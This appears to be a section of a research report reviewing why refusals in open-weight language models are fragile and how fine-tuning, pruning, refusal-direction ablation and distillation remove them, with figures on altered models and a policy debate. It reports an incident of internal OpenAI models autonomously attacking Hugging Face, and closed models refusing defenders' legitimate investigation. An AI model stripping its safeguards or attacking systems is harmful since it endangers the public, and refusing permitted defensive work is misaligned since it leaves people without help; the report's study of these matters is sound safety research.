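To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared each chat model's token predictions with those of its base model along a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The Llama chat model also often continued a harmful answer that was already under way, doing so in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens and 57.0% when given the first 40.

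Fine-tuning seems to undo the same thin layer. When the researchers trained the Llama chat model on harmful examples, its predictions shifted most at the start of the answer, and its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates. They then tested the explanation directly by changing the fine-tuning objective so that predictions for the first five tokens could not move far from the original model's. Later tokens were almost free to change. These are the Llama results for harmless data:

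| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the opening held in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Holding the opening words in place preserved most of the refusals. It reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks, but maths accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The preserved refusals are good evidence that the opening words matter for Llama 2. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless data never raised its harmful-answer rate above 2.9%.

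The depth of safety training also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the material in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe wording averaged 3.3 with the standard version and 9.0 with the staged one over tokens 20 to 100 of a response, well past its opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues deepened the Llama chat model's safety training by teaching it to return to a refusal even after a harmful start. The model then lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

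### A small share of the weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the weights behind refusals in two Llama 2 chat models. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusing but little for ordinary tasks. Without them, a model that had refused every harmful test request answered more than 90% of those requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. If refusals depend on so few weights, modest changes to those weights could stop the refusals and leave most other abilities working.

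Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a model has no separate safety part that a careful developer could leave alone. The weights that scored highest for safety were often important for other tasks too. When the researchers removed these weights, including the ones that ordinary tasks also needed, refusals disappeared but average accuracy fell to about 35%. The 3% excludes this overlap, so it leaves out much of what the model uses to refuse.

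In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to protect the safety weights. They fine-tuned the smaller model on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing up to 67% of its weights, choosing those that scored highest for safety. Freezing cut harmful compliance from 53% to 23% when they used ten examples, but only from 94% to 89% when they used 100. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

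So damaging a small set of weights can destroy a model's refusals, but keeping those weights intact does not preserve refusals. Freezing them therefore looks like an unpromising way to make fine-tuning safe, at least for these models. Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 chat family, and they identified refusals by stock phrases, so their count may overstate harmful compliance.

### A single direction

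Another explanation concerns a model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A direction is a particular pattern of change across that list, and researchers have found directions that correspond to sentiment, topic and the language of a text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that refusal also corresponds to a direction.

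"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Removing this direction made models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

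The pattern held for models whose developers had used different kinds of safety training, so it is probably not a quirk of one company's method. It suggests that refusals of very different requests, from fraud to weapons, depend on a shared signal. A change that weakens this signal could weaken all of them at once. This would help explain why people can deliberately remove refusals without making the model much less capable.

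It is less clear whether ordinary fine-tuning damages safety training in the same way, since Arditi and colleagues did not study that question. Han and Takahashi found only a weak relation between changes in a derivative's refusal signal and its loss of safety, which is some evidence that it does not.

Later work has also found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. Each category has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Yet strengthening or weakening any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all refusals,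 with extra features that shape the style of each kind. Some components of refusal remain even after researchers suppress a direction.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further qualifications. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, so the direction Arditi and colleagues identified is not unique. Zhao and colleagues found in the same year that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and that some attacks suppress refusal without changing the representation of harm. If fine-tuning works the same way, a derivative that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognise the harm.

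### The pull of pretraining

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that this imbalance makes models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour during further training, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a tool for compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it compactly. They then ask what happens to compression when a small new data set disturbs a model that has learned from a very large one (pretraining) and a much smaller one (safety training). Their theorem gives the approximate relation:

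loss of fit to the safety data ≈ k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger, the disturbance would damage the model's fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. The amount of data plays the part of stiffness.

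In their experiments on several models, aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model had come close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If that trend continues, the usual amount of safety training would become more fragile as models grow.

The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions. It treats the model as if it had learned from all three data sets at once, ignoring the order of training. It also assumes that the new data set is much smaller than the safety data set, which is often untrue in ordinary fine-tuning. Even a model that returned to its pretrained behavior would refuse some harmful requests, as base models do.

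The central idea, that more safety data makes refusals last longer, has some independent support. In the earlier experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, models trained on more safety examples stayed safer after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained versions of Llama and Qwen on either 256 or 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned each on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The versions trained on 10,000 complied with fewer harmful requests in all four comparisons, but the improvement was modest for nearly 40 times as much safety data. Their compliance rates were 5 to 26 percentage points lower, and the safest version still complied with 59.6% of harmful requests.

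These results fit less well with another claim by Ji and colleagues, that more thoroughly aligned models revert to their earlier behavior faster. All the versions Guo and colleagues compared started with zero harmful compliance, and it rose more slowly in those with more safety training.

### Updates that push against refusals

Each training step moves the weights in a direction calculated from the training examples (the gradient). To explain geometrically why safety training is easily lost, Zhang and colleagues compared the direction that would strengthen refusals with the directions that would improve maths or coding.

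The safety updates were much more concentrated than those for maths or code. In Llama, the ten strongest components accounted for 85% of the variation in the safety updates, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. Mistral and Qwen showed the same pattern. Most updates for harmless tasks also pointed partly against the safety updates, although some pointed the same way and would have strengthened refusals. On this account, training for a new task changes weights throughout the model, and some of those changes push against the few components on which refusals depend, doing more damage with every epoch.

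Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing, at each step, the part of the task update that opposed safety. After fine-tuning on code, Llama's harmful-compliance rate was 0.0%, compared with 28.5% under ordinary fine-tuning, and its coding score barely changed (98.0% instead of 98.3%). This supports the idea that the opposing part causes the loss of safety. But the method may also be training the model to refuse. After fine-tuning on maths, Mistral's rate was 1.8%, down from 23.6% before fine-tuning, whereas removing harmful changes should only preserve the original refusals.

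The geometric account could also explain why Hsiung and colleagues found greater damage when fine-tuning data resembled the original safety data, since similar examples are likely to change the same weights. But overlap between updates cannot fully explain the damage. Guo and colleagues used two ranking methods from earlier research to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama on them. Harmful compliance still rose to between 52.7% and 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. The low-conflict examples did less damage than the random ones in five of the six comparisons and more in the other.

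The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Guo and colleagues ranked the examples before fine-tuning began, while Zhang and colleagues measured conflict at every step, as the weights changed. An example that looks harmless at the start may weaken refusals later in training. The results show that a developer cannot make fine-tuning safe just by screening out the worst examples beforehand.

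### Does the model still recognise harm?

Guo and colleagues propose that a model forms internal representations of harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training mainly connects these to refusals near the end of the model's calculation. Fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs this connection.

The researchers first measured how strongly a model's refusals respond to small changes in its weights. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, this sensitivity fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer. For science questions, the same part became only 1.2 times as sensitive. The researchers then tracked the fine-tuned model's leaning towards refusal or compliance through its layers. The refusal signal still grew in the later layers, as it had before fine-tuning, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher.

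They also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is not strong evidence that the problem lies in the final layer, because a model picks its next token almost directly from that layer's state. Copying it would carry over the safe model's choice wherever in the network the decision was made. The effect of copying a layer also grew steadily with depth, which is better evidence of a late change but does not prove one.

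*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives separate evidence that a model's recognition of harm extends further into an answer than its refusals do. It tests the model's internal state partway through harmful answers. That state distinguishes harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as the answer gets longer, but the signal appears mainly at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and only faintly in the words of the answer. A model can apparently have a clear internal signal of harm and still continue the harmful answer.

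The speed of recovery supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase, without further training, cut the harmful compliance rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version of Llama with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The phrase adds no new knowledge, so the model must still have had much of what it needed to refuse.

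Refusing may simply be quick to learn, which would also explain the ten-example result. The fixed-phrase result isn't conclusive either, since Qi, Panda and colleagues had already shown that the same trick works on base models with no safety training. Guo and colleagues tested two model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters in English, so the routing account still needs checking on larger models and in other languages.

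### Refusals as memorised phrases

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are both quick to learn and quick to lose because many models word them almost identically, whatever the request. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its replies to ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of them.

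In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence at about the same speed. Within roughly 100 steps it was giving them almost word for word, even in response to harmful requests it had not seen. Learning a fixed refusal therefore looks much like memorising an arbitrary string. The fixed refusal also required much larger changes to the weights at the start of training than the tailored answers did, which suggests it was further from what the model would naturally write.

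They then tested which kind of safe answer lasts. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned each on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply before and after the fine-tuning. The tailored answers explain why a request is harmful and suggest an alternative.

| Base model | Fixed refusals | Replies from the matching instruct model | Tailored answers |
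|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on tailored answers ended up safest in all three cases, but most of that advantage was there from the start. Between the two measurements, Qwen's harmful replies rose by 30 points with tailored answers and by 26 with fixed refusals. Llama was the only model for which tailored answers led to the smallest increase. The results therefore support the claim that tailored answers are better safety training more strongly than the claim that their effects last longer.

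Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also tried the remedy for shallow alignment, which trains the model to refuse after a harmful start. It made Qwen and Llama give more harmful replies even before any further fine-tuning. With fixed refusals, Llama's harmful-reply rate at that point was 77.4%, compared with 41.9% without the remedy. The researchers think that training examples with unsafe text before the refusal can teach the model to produce unsafe text. Qi, Panda and colleagues had applied the remedy to a chat model that already refused reliably, which may be why it worked for them.

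Preference training made one model much safer at first, but the effect did not survive further training. After training on ordinary safety preferences, an instruct version of Mistral gave harmful replies 0.1% of the time, which rose to 75.4% after fine-tuning on harmless data. When the preferences favoured natural, helpful answers, the rate rose from 0.2% to 71.3%. A near-perfect safety score at release is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave after someone else has trained it.

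## How much effort does deliberate removal take, and what remains afterwards?

Anyone with a modest laptop can now remove the refusals from a small open-weight model in minutes. Most people who want such a model don't need to do this themselves, because others have already published thousands. The altered model keeps most of its knowledge and general ability, though how much depends on the method. It answers requests that it used to decline, but removing refusals does not make those answers more accurate, and some kinds of fine-tuning make them much less accurate.

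### The falling cost of removal

In 2023 Lermen and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then the largest chat model Meta had released, for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). That figure doesn't include the skilled work of preparing the data and running the training. The same paper cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service.

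Refusal ablation removed most of the remaining difficulty. It edits the weights to suppress the refusal signal described in the previous section. It needs no training run, and free tools now automate it. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes how the FT used one of these tools to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then responded on subjects the original had refused to discuss.

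The Financial Times ran its tests with Alice, an AI security company. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News the same month, Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says that removing a model's safety training used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. He says it now takes internet access and a laptop costing about $400.

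Altered versions also appear soon after a release. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that counters terrorism online, found that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear in less than three days. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) adds that for one Alibaba model the delay was less than a day. If an upstream developer discovered a serious problem in the first week, altered versions would probably already be in circulation.

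These times and prices apply to removing refusals from fairly small models. A cheap laptop cannot hold the largest open-weight models, so anyone who wants an unrestricted copy of one has to pay for much more powerful machines to alter and run it. Removing refusals also takes much less work than training a model to be better at a harmful task, which requires suitable exercises, a way to score the results and far more computing.

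### How many altered models there are

| Date | What the figure covers | Number | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face | About 600 | NPR |
| May 2026 | The same label | Over 6,000 | NPR |
| May 2026 | Models made with Weidmann's tool | Over 3,500 | Weidmann |
| Late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories advertising a model as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 | Tech Against Terrorism |

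Only the first two rows count the same thing, and they show a tenfold rise in about two years. The last row covers every method of removal and relies on uploaders' descriptions of their models, so it does not show that the number grew fivefold over the summer. Some repositories may also hold the same altered model in different compressed formats. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* (2026) puts the total number of models on Hugging Face at more than three million, which would make those advertised as uncensored about 1%.

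Weidmann told the Financial Times that models made with his tool had been downloaded 13 million times. This is his own figure, and there may be fewer users than downloads, because one person may download several versions and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. The figure is evidence of substantial demand, but not of how people use the models.

There is little evidence about how people use these altered models, because they run on users' own computers and the developers cannot see the requests. The NPR story mentions X accounts that claimed to have made pornography with altered models, a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the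 models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is weak reassurance because private use leaves few traces, but the claims made in chat rooms are not strong evidence of danger either.

### Twenty-one models, all altered

In August 2026 several outlets reported that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 open-weight models. The study behind those reports is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The University of Waterloo, one of the institutions involved, described the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models in its statement *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. All 21 are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Some are base models, and five are versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

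Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of modification on each model, from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks. For each pairing of model and modification, they searched for the settings that did the most damage to safety. A judge scored every answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing it was. The researchers accepted a modification only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth, so a model that had scored 40% had to score at least 36% afterwards.

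The most damaging modification of each of the 21 models, including the five hardened versions, produced an average harmfulness score above 0.74. This is a worst case. Someone who tries one method once will often do less damage than researchers who search systematically, but a determined attacker can also search systematically.

This finding is more convincing than many earlier ones because the researchers limited how much ability the models could lose. When they let models lose a fifth instead of a tenth, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two small Qwen3 models. With no limit, some models scored as very harmful even though the modification had severely impaired the abilities that would make their answers useful. A study that reports only compliance might therefore count a badly damaged model as a dangerous one.

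A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, so the score does not measure correctness. Safety tests also agree only moderately on how much damage a modification has done. The rise in this score correlated with the rise in three others at between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Tech Against Terrorism tested models that other people had altered, using requests that someone planning an attack might make. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 after ablation. All 13 altered models failed the test, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). The fall in Llama's score is better evidence of ablation's effect than these failures, because one complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail, and 81 of the 134 models in the main survey gave at least one.

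The survey also shows that intact safeguards are far from complete. Models gave a usable answer to just under 2% of requests when the user claimed to be a terrorist, but to 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Removal turns a model that usually refuses, but sometimes complies when the user lies about their purpose, into one that almost never refuses.

### What different kinds of removal do to other abilities

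Two methods can produce similar refusal rates but leave very different models. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, April 2026) compared refusal ablation with fine-tuning on harmless data mixed with a small share of harmful examples. Halloran applied both methods to three general models and three reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests and its average loss across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, as a percentage of its original scores.

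| Model | Refusals: original | After fine-tuning | After ablation | Ability lost: fine-tuning | Ability lost: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
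| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Fine-tuning removed more refusals in three of the six models, and ablation removed more in the other three. Fine-tuning reduced other abilities by 13.4% on average, and ablation by 2.2%. Much of the fine-tuning loss came from a sharp drop in the ability to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of this ability fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning, but was 80.3 after ablation. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.3 to 58.1 after fine-tuning and to 68.2 after ablation.

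Ablation worked less well on reasoning models, cutting their refusals by 29.3% on average, compared with 74.4% for the general models. However, reasoning models had weaker refusals to begin with, so there was less to remove. After ablation, the Qwen3 reasoning model still refused 70.6% of harmful requests, and it lost more ability than it did with fine-tuning.

Halloran's fine-tuned models also made more things up. He had the models summarise long conversations and measured how often the summaries contradicted the source. Fine-tuning raised that rate by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while ablation lowered it by 1.7. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B contradicted the source in 96.7% of summaries, against 54.7% for the original and 43.3% for the ablated version. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, hallucination rates rose by 8.9 points with fine-tuning and 3.6 with ablation.

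A model that contradicts its source in almost every summary is unlikely to be reliable on any complicated task, including a harmful one. A novice who needs help with such a task may also lack the expertise to notice the model's mistakes. A model's compliance with harmful requests is therefore a poor measure of how much it would help a novice, probably most of all for carelessly fine-tuned models.

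The same pattern appeared when Halloran measured harmful skill more directly. He used each altered model to write prompts meant to bypass the safeguards of two other models. Ablated models did better than their originals in all 12 comparisons, while fine-tuned ones did worse in six. His test of help with cyberattacks is less informative for some models. The original Llama-3.1-8B, for example, already helped with 98.1% of the requests, so altering it could barely raise that rate.

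The comparison does not show that fine-tuning must damage a model this much, because Halloran used one fine-tuning recipe for all six models. Hossain and colleagues instead searched for settings that removed refusals while keeping general ability, and they found at least one successful modification for every model. Halloran's result is more relevant to casual users, who usually use a method without adjusting its settings. For them, ablation is easier and leaves a more capable model, which may help explain why it has become the most common method. According to the NPR story, researchers at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska found that ablated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered in all other ways.

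When Halloran then fine-tuned the ablated models on ordinary instructions, their success at attacking other models fell by an average of 37.5%, with little loss of general ability. Someone who wants an unrestricted model has no reason to do this, but a developer who unknowingly builds on an ablated model might benefit from it.

### A wider gap in larger models

Larger models usually know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on instruct models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used the measure from the first section, which multiplies accuracy on hazardous biology questions by compliance. After they removed the safeguards, models of every size complied at high rates and kept most of their accuracy. Accuracy rose with model size, so the product did too.

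The absolute numbers need careful interpretation, partly because lucky guesses inflate the gap most in the smallest models. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues used only two removal methods and small data sets, which they warn may not reveal everything a model can do. The upward trend with size seems more reliable than the value for any single model.

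The trend matters because open-weight models keep improving. Historically, they have lagged the leading closed models by 6 to 12 months, according to the Financial Times report, while Hossain and colleagues put the lag at only several months. Over the same period, the models' abilities have changed more than the methods for removing their refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test called malicious fine-tuning, which goes well beyond removing refusals. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they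 trained the model to solve hacking exercises by writing and running code.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. It may have slightly increased biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

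*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in biological work. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would do.

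Comparing a new model with existing open-weight ones is a reasonable way to judge what one release adds. But if every developer does this, the capability of publicly available models can rise a long way without any single release seeming important. If each new model scores two points above the best earlier one, no release advances the frontier much, but after ten the public has a model 20 points better. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025), call OpenAI's standard a moving target, tied to the company's own framework and applied without outside oversight. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

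That conclusion applied to the models of 2025, and stronger open-weight models need their own tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns OpenAI's approach into a general rule that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. It also says they should treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one, because a company can keep refusals, instructions and monitoring around a closed model, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can build on its measured ability.

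Developers have said less about how they apply such a rule. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release versions it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Neither statement mentions training the model for misuse before testing it. Without that step, an evaluator may underestimate what others can do with the weights.

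### Reasons to remove refusals

People also have legitimate reasons to want models that do not refuse. Evaluators use them to find out what a model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Schwartz says these models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska counterterrorism centre, suggests police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, argues that nobody should treat "abliterated" as another word for "harmful", and he gave CBS News a recent example from his own company. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By Jernite's account, when Hugging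 Face's staff tried to investigate, advanced closed models refused to help because they mistook the work for an attempted attack, so the staff used Chinese open-weight models instead.

The episode is good evidence that refusals can get in the way of defence. It is weaker evidence for ablation, because the account describes open-weight models but does not mention anyone removing their safeguards. If unmodified models were enough, the problem was that the closed models were too cautious, and their developers could also fix that by placing fewer restrictions on verified security staff. But defenders may not have time to apply for special access during an attack, and running a model on their own computers also keeps sensitive evidence in-house.

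More broadly, Weidmann told NPR that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a small number of companies deciding what is acceptable to ask. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Better-designed refusals would not address the part of his argument about who sets the limits.

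### The critics' reply

Critics reject the comparison with a search engine because a chatbot, even when it returns the same facts, can also encourage the person using it. Hunter told NPR that he worries less about the information than about the cheerful encouragement some altered models give to people planning violence, especially those with no other social contact. CBS News reports that an altered Llama model responded "A clever and concerning plan!" to a request for help with violence, then listed tactics.

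The critics' other main point is that nobody can undo a release. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), which reports Tech Against Terrorism's earlier pilot tests, argues that people can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model. The evidence from the 21 models supports this for small models. Whether an irreversible release is also catastrophic depends on how capable the model is, so the size of the safety gap matters more to this argument than the number of altered copies.

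Tech Against Terrorism does not ask for an end to open-weight releases. Among other things, it wants developers to test, before release, how hard it is to remove each model's safety training, publish the results, and hold back models that fail a common safety test. It wants hosting companies to exclude altered models that fail an independent test from search results and recommendations, and to verify the identity of people who want them. Jernite called the benchmark useful, but said some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind the 21-model study, also defends open-weight models as essential to AI research and accountability.

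Hosting sites have so far banned some harmful content, but not everything that could be misused. Hugging Face says that it moderates content continuously and acts on models that break its rules, and Qazinform reports that it removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy. Many uncensored models remain on the site, which shows that it does not treat removing refusals as a violation in itself. In Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* (2026), Hugging Face's policy director, Irene Solaiman, describes the platform as necessarily permissive and worries that repeated cyberattacks could force open platforms to restrict access, for instance by letting only verified members publish. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code with educational value even if someone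 could misuse it.

These choices affect how useful a removable safeguard is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that safeguards can be worthwhile even when skilled users can remove them, because they still deter opportunistic ones. In its simplified model, releasing with safeguards is better than releasing without them when:

δm + (any advantage in reversibility) > βfd + (other benefits lost)

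Here m is the amount of misuse, δ the share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter, d the model's use in defence, f the friction that safeguards add to that use, and β the weight given to defence. In an invented case where m is 100, βd is 400, f is 5% and the other terms are ignored, the safeguards reduce weighted defensive use by 20 units. They are worth having if they deter 30% of the misuse, because they then prevent 30 units. If free, ready-made altered copies cut the deterrence to 10%, the safeguards prevent only 10 units and do more harm than good.

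Nobody has measured δ, so it is unclear which case is closer to reality. Hosting sites can influence δ. An altered copy on the first page of search results deters nobody, but having to pass an identity check or search elsewhere may put off people acting on impulse. This effect is limited because copies can move to other sites, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face take altered models down.

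## What does a model trained on another model's answers inherit?

An ablated or fine-tuned copy still contains most of the original weights. Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, so the student learns only from the teacher's answers. If those answers contain no refusals, the student does not learn to refuse from them, and the training may weaken its existing refusals. Training on a teacher's refusals does not reliably help either. In one 2026 experiment, it made two of three students measurably less safe. A student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in the data, but the evidence for this comes from students that began as the same model as their teacher.

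### How distillation works

The developer chooses a set of prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to give similar answers. How much the student can learn depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see.

A developer who holds the teacher's weights can read the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "The" 0.08 and "Lyon" 0.02. The student gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

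KL(teacher ‖ student) = sum over all tokens v of p_t(v) × log(p_t(v) / p_s(v))

Here p_t is the teacher's probability and p_s the student's. In the example the sum is about 0.38, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink this number at every position in the answer. Developers often combine it with ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers:

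L = (1 − α) × (loss on reference answers) + α × KL(teacher ‖ student)

In this formula, α sets how much the teacher counts. Some developers also soften both sets of probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so its less likely choices count for more. However, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) found that raising the temperature significantly reduced how closely students resembled their teachers.

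A developer who reaches the teacher through a paid service may see only its text. The student then trains on the teacher's answers with the same loss used to fine-tune on human-written ones. If the teacher writes "Paris", the student learns to make "Paris" more likely but learns nothing about the teacher's second choice. A developer can recover some of this missing information by collecting many answers to the same prompt, since the invented teacher would begin about 80 of 1,000 answers with "The".

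### Where the student's refusals come from

As in ordinary fine-tuning, the student is trained only on prompts the developer chose. If those are all programming questions, a careful teacher has no reason to refuse them, so the student could match its answers perfectly and still help with fraud when the teacher would refuse.

The student's response to that request depends on its starting weights and on how training changed them. Suppose two developers distil the same programming answers, one into a base model and the other into an instruct model with safety training. The first student will refuse roughly what a base model refuses. The second starts with the instruct model's refusals, but it has the same risk of losing them as any other fine-tuned model.

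### Harmless lessons, less safe students

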